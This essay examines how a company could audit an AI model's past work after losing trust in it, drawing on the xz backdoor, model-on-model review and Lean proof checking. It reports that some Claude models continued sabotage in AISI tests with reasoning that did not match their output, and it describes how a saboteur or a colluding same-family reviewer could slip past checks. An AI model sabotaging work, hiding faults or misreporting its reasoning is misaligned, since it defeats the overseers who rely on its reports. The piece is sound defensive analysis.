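The monitoring that Anthropic lists in its risk reports is mainly useful for catching sabotage soon after it happens. The company has also tested whether it can recognise a saboteur by examining the model. On its Alignment Science Blog, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) describe three models trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and did not flag either of two harmless models. The result is encouraging, but a method that catches half of such models would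 catch all three one time in eight. The models were also not trained to hide their sabotage, whereas Tan did hide the xz backdoor.

In 2026, Anthropic searched a large archive of chats for misuse rather than sabotage. The Next Web reported that the company had run 133 million chats with contractors without its bioweapon filters. Claude Sonnet 5 later searched the saved logs, and staff read 62 conversations flagged as high-risk. They found no misuse that would have given an attacker practical help. The strength of this evidence depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed, and sabotage is probably harder to recognise than a question about weapons.

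OpenAI also concluded from the internal model it suspended that a series of steps can lead to something nobody would approve, even if each step looks acceptable. Most of the detection tests gave the reviewer one paper, program or plan at a time, so they cannot show whether a reviewer would notice sabotage spread over several changes, as Tan's was.

### A model reviewing its own family

A company has practical reasons to have its own models check each other's work. Its code and documents stay in-house, and its newest model may be the most capable reviewer it can get. Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 review the August 2026 risk report and gave it access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, according to The Next Web. An outside reviewer would rarely get so much access.

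Dong's results suggest that related models can be capable reviewers, but may be too lenient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed the same programs, written by Claude Haiku 4.5. When Dong counted only objections serious enough to block a program, Sonnet's detection rate was 26.4 percentage points lower than GPT's. When any objection counted, Sonnet caught 59.1% of the faulty programs and GPT 34.5%, so Sonnet flagged more of them but rated many of the problems as minor. Sonnet's higher rate was partly due to objecting more often in general, as it also objected to 34.0% of the correct programs, compared with 19.3% for GPT. The two models ran with different settings, and Dong does not conclude that Claude favours related models.

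The evidence for shared blind spots is stronger. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if they come from the same developer or share a basic design. An outside model should therefore be a better second reader, but this advantage may be shrinking. The same study found that more accurate models agree more often when they err, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as their abilities improve.

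Litvak's experiment shows that mixing reviewers helps, but only to a degree. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, while pooling all the systems raised the total from 71 to 93. If the eleven systems in Litvak's ranking had missed errors independently, the chance of all eleven missing a particular one would have been about 1 in 6,500, and together they would almost certainly have found all 100. Instead, models from three companies and two commercial review tools all missed the same seven errors.

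A reviewer that shared the saboteur's aims would be worse than one that shared its blind spots, because it could see the sabotage and keep quiet. There is little direct evidence on this. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Claude models research tasks in which earlier actions had already begun to undermine the work. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 Preview in none. In most of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning did not match its output. The institute found no cases of a model starting sabotage unprompted.

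Continuing a task is different from auditing one, so these percentages do not measure how often a model would hide a related model's faults. They do make it hard to assume that it never would. A company can still use the faults that a related model reports, because people can check them. If the related model reports no faults, the company should give that less weight than the same result from an equally capable unrelated model.

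## How an audit of an AI's past work could be run

No AI company appears to have published a plan for re-examining a model's past work after losing trust in it. The xz response suggests a six-step plan, although the responders were improvising and sometimes did things in the wrong order. Anything an auditor would have to add for an AI model is inferred here, because nobody has publicly tried such an audit.

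| Step | Precedent | Inference for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the records, then cut access | GitHub locked the repository and hid the history | Save the transcripts and the model itself |
| Choose a revert point | Debian, Gentoo, Julia and others | Choose one for each system |
| List everything the model touched | The search for Tan's work in other projects | Use session logs instead of names |
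| Trace what people built on it | Ubuntu's rebuild, Binarly's scan of Docker Hub | Include decisions and ideas |
| Sort the work by how to check it | Parts of Collin's review | Sort everything before reading any of it |
| Keep, redo or drop each part | Collin's removal of the ifunc code | Compare the costs for each part |

### Before anyone reads the code

A company should copy its records before it blocks the model, or make them read-only at the moment it does. The copy should go somewhere the model has never had permission to write to, because AI agents may maintain the systems that store the logs. Staff would also have to switch off any automatic deletion of old transcripts. If the model is still doing damage, they have to cut its access at once and accept that they may lose some evidence.

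The company should also keep the model, its settings and the instructions it worked under. Otherwise nobody can question the model later or give it the same task again.

Reverting to an earlier version mainly gives time for the audit, and Debian was right to call its own revert a stop-gap. A company with mostly AI-written code can't revert everything to one date, but it can decide system by system. The program that protects its passwords might go back to the last version that people had read closely, while an internal tool for drawing charts could stay as it is for months. The company should check what suspect work each choice leaves in place. OpenCSW's maintainer chose xz 5.2.9 to avoid Tan's code, but that version still contained some of it.

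Auditors should list what the model touched using session logs and access records rather than the names on commits, which misled people even in Tan's case. The list should include settings the model changed, data it prepared and other people's work it approved. Approvals are easy to forget, but a change that only the model reviewed has had no trustworthy review.

Bylines can be even less useful than commit names for tracing who did the work. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by AI and listed the author of each as "OpenAI", which Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) calls highly unusual in mathematics. A reader cannot tell from this byline who or what wrote a given argument. If OpenAI came to distrust one of its models, it would need its own records to find the papers that model had worked on.

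The same release includes a small example of tracing. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. Finding the dependent papers was probably easy, because all three were in one day-old collection. It would have been harder a year later, when other mathematicians might have built on them. Decisions inside a company are harder still to trace, because people seldom write down which experiment changed their mind. An auditor would have to ask them, starting with anyone who had dropped a safety measure or approved a later model.

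### Sorting the work

Collin went through Tan's commits month by month. An auditor of an AI's past work would have far more to examine, so they should first work out what evidence they would need to trust each piece if the AI were dishonest.

| Way to become confident | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check the result | A formal proof, a file that a standard tool can regenerate, a change that only moves lines | The check may test the wrong thing |
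| Repeat or rewrite the work | An experiment, a short program, a set of training data | The new author may make the same mistake |
| Read it and judge | A system's design, the choice of a safety test, a research summary | The reader may miss the fault |

Collin did all of this, though he didn't call it sorting. He regenerated the binary translation files, rewrote a memory calculation he found hard to read, and worked through the decoder changes by reasoning and experiment. Debian's reproducible builds also belong in the first row.

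Different parts of one piece of work may need to be audited in different ways. An experiment might consist of a program that someone can rewrite, a calculation that anyone can check, and a conclusion that someone has to judge. Splitting the work up takes time, but it leaves less for people to read.

### Proofs as work that needs no trusted author

Mathematicians had this problem before AI models wrote papers. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls it a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can verify every result. One answer is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step, whether or not the author was honest. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Lean* that the part that does the checking is small and that other programs can check the same proof again.

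OpenAI's manuscripts report solutions or progress on 372 problems. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. None of the three withdrawn papers had any. This is only weak evidence that Lean catches such errors, because all three papers failed through the same mistake and more than half of the collection had no Lean code.

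Xena also sets out questions to ask before accepting a theorem as correct because Lean checked it, particularly when an AI wrote the code. These are probably the closest thing to a published procedure for auditing finished AI work, though they cover only mathematics and are not aimed at sabotage. By mid-November 2026 nobody had systematically checked OpenAI's release against them, though the blog's author had no reason to expect failures.

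Auditors would first check whether the formal statement matches the claim in the paper. In Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of 3 or more. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because it also allows zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a properly written statement, although it would reject any attempted proof. A saboteur would want the opposite mistake, a statement slightly weaker than the real one, because that could have a valid proof.

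An expert can usually spot a mistake in a theorem statement that is two lines of code long. In late 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is famously long. The file containing the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. One blogger who wrote about the proof had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is good evidence against an accidental error, since a careless definition would probably have broken the proof. It is weaker evidence against sabotage, because a saboteur would choose a wrong definition that still allowed the proof to be completed.

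Xena counts 290 theorems for which OpenAI published Lean code and estimates that in about 38 of them the code leaves out the paper's main theorem. In one of those papers, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result. OpenAI never said that the code covered more. Still, an auditor who marked every paper with Lean code as verified would be wrong in about 13% of cases.

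Running the check can also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic produced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the blog's author ran out of memory trying to compile it, so Anthropic lent the author a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. That was reasonable between people who trusted each other, but an auditor should use a machine that neither the company nor the suspect model controls. The author sensibly ran the code in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in theory delete files. A second checking program is also worthwhile, because Lean has had a fault in the part that decides whether a proof is valid.

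### What a checked proof leaves open

A checked proof can still come with a wrong explanation. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty argument for a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the expression wrongly. They asked the chatbot to translate the argument into Lean, and it wrote a correct proof instead. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might think the original argument had passed the check.

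Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written paper uses four extra derivatives, while the matching Lean estimate uses five and is therefore weaker. They say the Lean code gives no assurance about the written proof, but they do not say the written proof is wrong. They want such papers to go through the same peer review as any other. An auditor could keep the theorem and treat the written argument as unchecked, which would matter if someone had copied a step from the paper into other work.

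Proofs and Prompts raises the more basic objection that believing a result because Lean checked it amounts to an appeal to authority. This matters a good deal to a mathematician who wants to understand the result, but less in an audit, where the authority only has to be independent of the suspect.

People are starting to apply the same kind of checking to ordinary software. De Moura describes how a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean in early 2026 and proved the code correct for every possible input. A similar proof for xz could have addressed much of Joey Hess's worry about a second flaw in the decompressor. It would not have stopped the backdoor Freund found, because the source code would still have compressed and restored data correctly. The auditor would also have to show that the running program came from the proved source and contained nothing else.

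### Work to repeat, and work to judge

Most AI work has no formal proof, but an auditor can often repeat it. OpenAI's models took an average of three hours per result, according to Proofs and Prompts. If that average applies to each manuscript, all 722 took about 2,200 hours of model time, which many copies of a model running at once could repeat in about a day. Large training runs would cost far more to repeat, so a company might repeat only those whose results affected something important.

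The new author should be told the purpose of the work but not shown the old code, or they may copy its fault into the new version. They also shouldn't rely on the old tests if the suspect model wrote them. If a repeated experiment gives the same answer, confidence in the result rises, though less if both authors used the same faulty data. If the answers differ, somebody has to find out why, and the cause may well be an honest mistake in the new version.

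The remaining work depends on whether the model judged well, which no program can check. For example, the model may have recommended one safety test over another, or decided that a strange result was not worth following up. The reader also has to consider what the model left out. In Litvak's test, the errors that every reviewer missed were omissions.

An auditor can sometimes avoid the question by asking what the company would do if it had never received the advice. For example, if the company stopped a safety check because the model reported that the check was useless, it could bring the check back until someone has repeated the experiment behind that report. Libarchive's maintainers did much the same when they restored the filter that Tan had removed.

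Where people have to read the changes themselves, the company can measure their detection rate by planting harmless faults among the suspect changes and keeping a secret list of them. The planted faults would have to resemble real sabotage, which is difficult, and the company would have to remember to remove them afterwards.

### What it would cost

Suppose a company has 50,000 changes made by a model it distrusts. Reading each for ten minutes would take one person about 8,300 hours, or between four and five years, and ten minutes is too short to catch anything subtle.

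Now suppose that independent checks or rewriting cover 90% of the changes. People can spend 45 minutes on each of the other 5,000, which takes 3,750 hours. The checks cost something as well. If each covered change needs an average of two minutes of somebody's time, mostly to look into failed checks, that adds 1,500 hours and brings the total to 5,250. With the same times per change, the result depends heavily on how much the checks can cover:

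| Share covered by checks or rewriting | Hours of reading | Hours on checks | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18,750 | 833 | 19,583 |
| 80% | 7,500 | 1,333 | 8,833 |
| 90% | 3,750 | 1,500 | 5,250 |
| 95% | 1,875 | 1,583 | 3,458 |

At 80%, sorting takes slightly longer than a quick read of everything, but it could still be the better choice because 45 minutes on a difficult change is worth more than ten minutes on each of several easy ones. At 90%, sorting saves time if the checks and rewriting take less than about six minutes per covered change.

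These totals leave out repairs. If 15% of the 5,000 changes were faulty, as with the University of Minnesota's commits to the Linux kernel, 750 would need fixing, which would take another 750 hours at an hour each. Readers would probably also miss some sabotage. If the 5,000 changes included eight planted faults and careful readers found 70% of them, two or three would remain.

### When it is cheaper to revert everything

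The alternative is to throw out all 50,000 changes and make the useful ones again. Say that it takes 500 hours to get the company's systems working after the revert, and that each change worth having again takes half an hour of human time. If u is the share worth having again, the cost in hours is

500 + 25,000u.

If u, the share of the changes that the company needs, is below 0.19, reverting everything takes less time than the 5,250-hour audit, and the company should revert. If it needs half of the changes, reverting takes 13,000 hours, much longer than the audit.

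Reverting also removes sabotage that a review would have missed, provided the revert point is early enough. This is an advantage even when reverting and rebuilding takes about as many hours as reviewing. But the company has to do without the lost features while people rebuild them, and the rebuilt versions will have new bugs.

The answer could change if another AI model did the rebuilding. If each change then needed only five minutes of human time, remaking all 50,000 would take about 4,700 hours, including the 500 for repairs, and reverting everything would always take less time than the audit. But five minutes leaves little time to check the new model's work, so the company would have to trust that model, which is a bad idea if the two models come from the same family.

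Reverting is most attractive soon after the work was done, before other people have built on it, as Debian found with xz. A company should therefore decide separately for each system whether to revert or audit. It would probably discard last month's experimental tools and audit the code that other systems depend on.

### Outside auditors and the White House accord

A company that audits its own model has an interest in a clean result. On 29 September 2026, six large companies promised to bring in outsiders when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that "super intelligence" here means AI in general, and lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. By December the White House listed SpaceX in place of xAI.

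According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies should have four layers of oversight under the accord: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The controls are for monitoring what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment. Mascellino's summary includes no duty to re-examine code or research that a model has already produced.

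The most useful term for a retrospective audit is the requirement that companies remedy the problems their checks identify. If an auditor found that a model had been sabotaging code, it would be odd to call the problem remedied while the code stayed in use. But a company could equally interpret the requirement as met once it had withdrawn the model.

In December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. All of these commitments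 are voluntary, though President Trump called the accord morally binding.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is fair. An auditor who agreed to a narrow scope could issue a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system.

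Scope would matter even more in an audit of past work, because the company would supply the list of what the model had worked on. If the list left out the model's code reviews, the auditor might never learn of them. The auditor should be able to search the session logs directly and choose which work to examine. It would also help to know whether the audit firm had used the same model for its own work.

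Desai wants reports to state what the assessors excluded. Collin did some of this when he wrote that he had not reviewed the .github directory, so others could see the gap. Desai also worries that smaller developers will not be able to afford a thorough assessment. A firm with ten employees could not spend 5,250 hours reviewing one model's work, and would probably have to revert much of it or keep using unchecked code.
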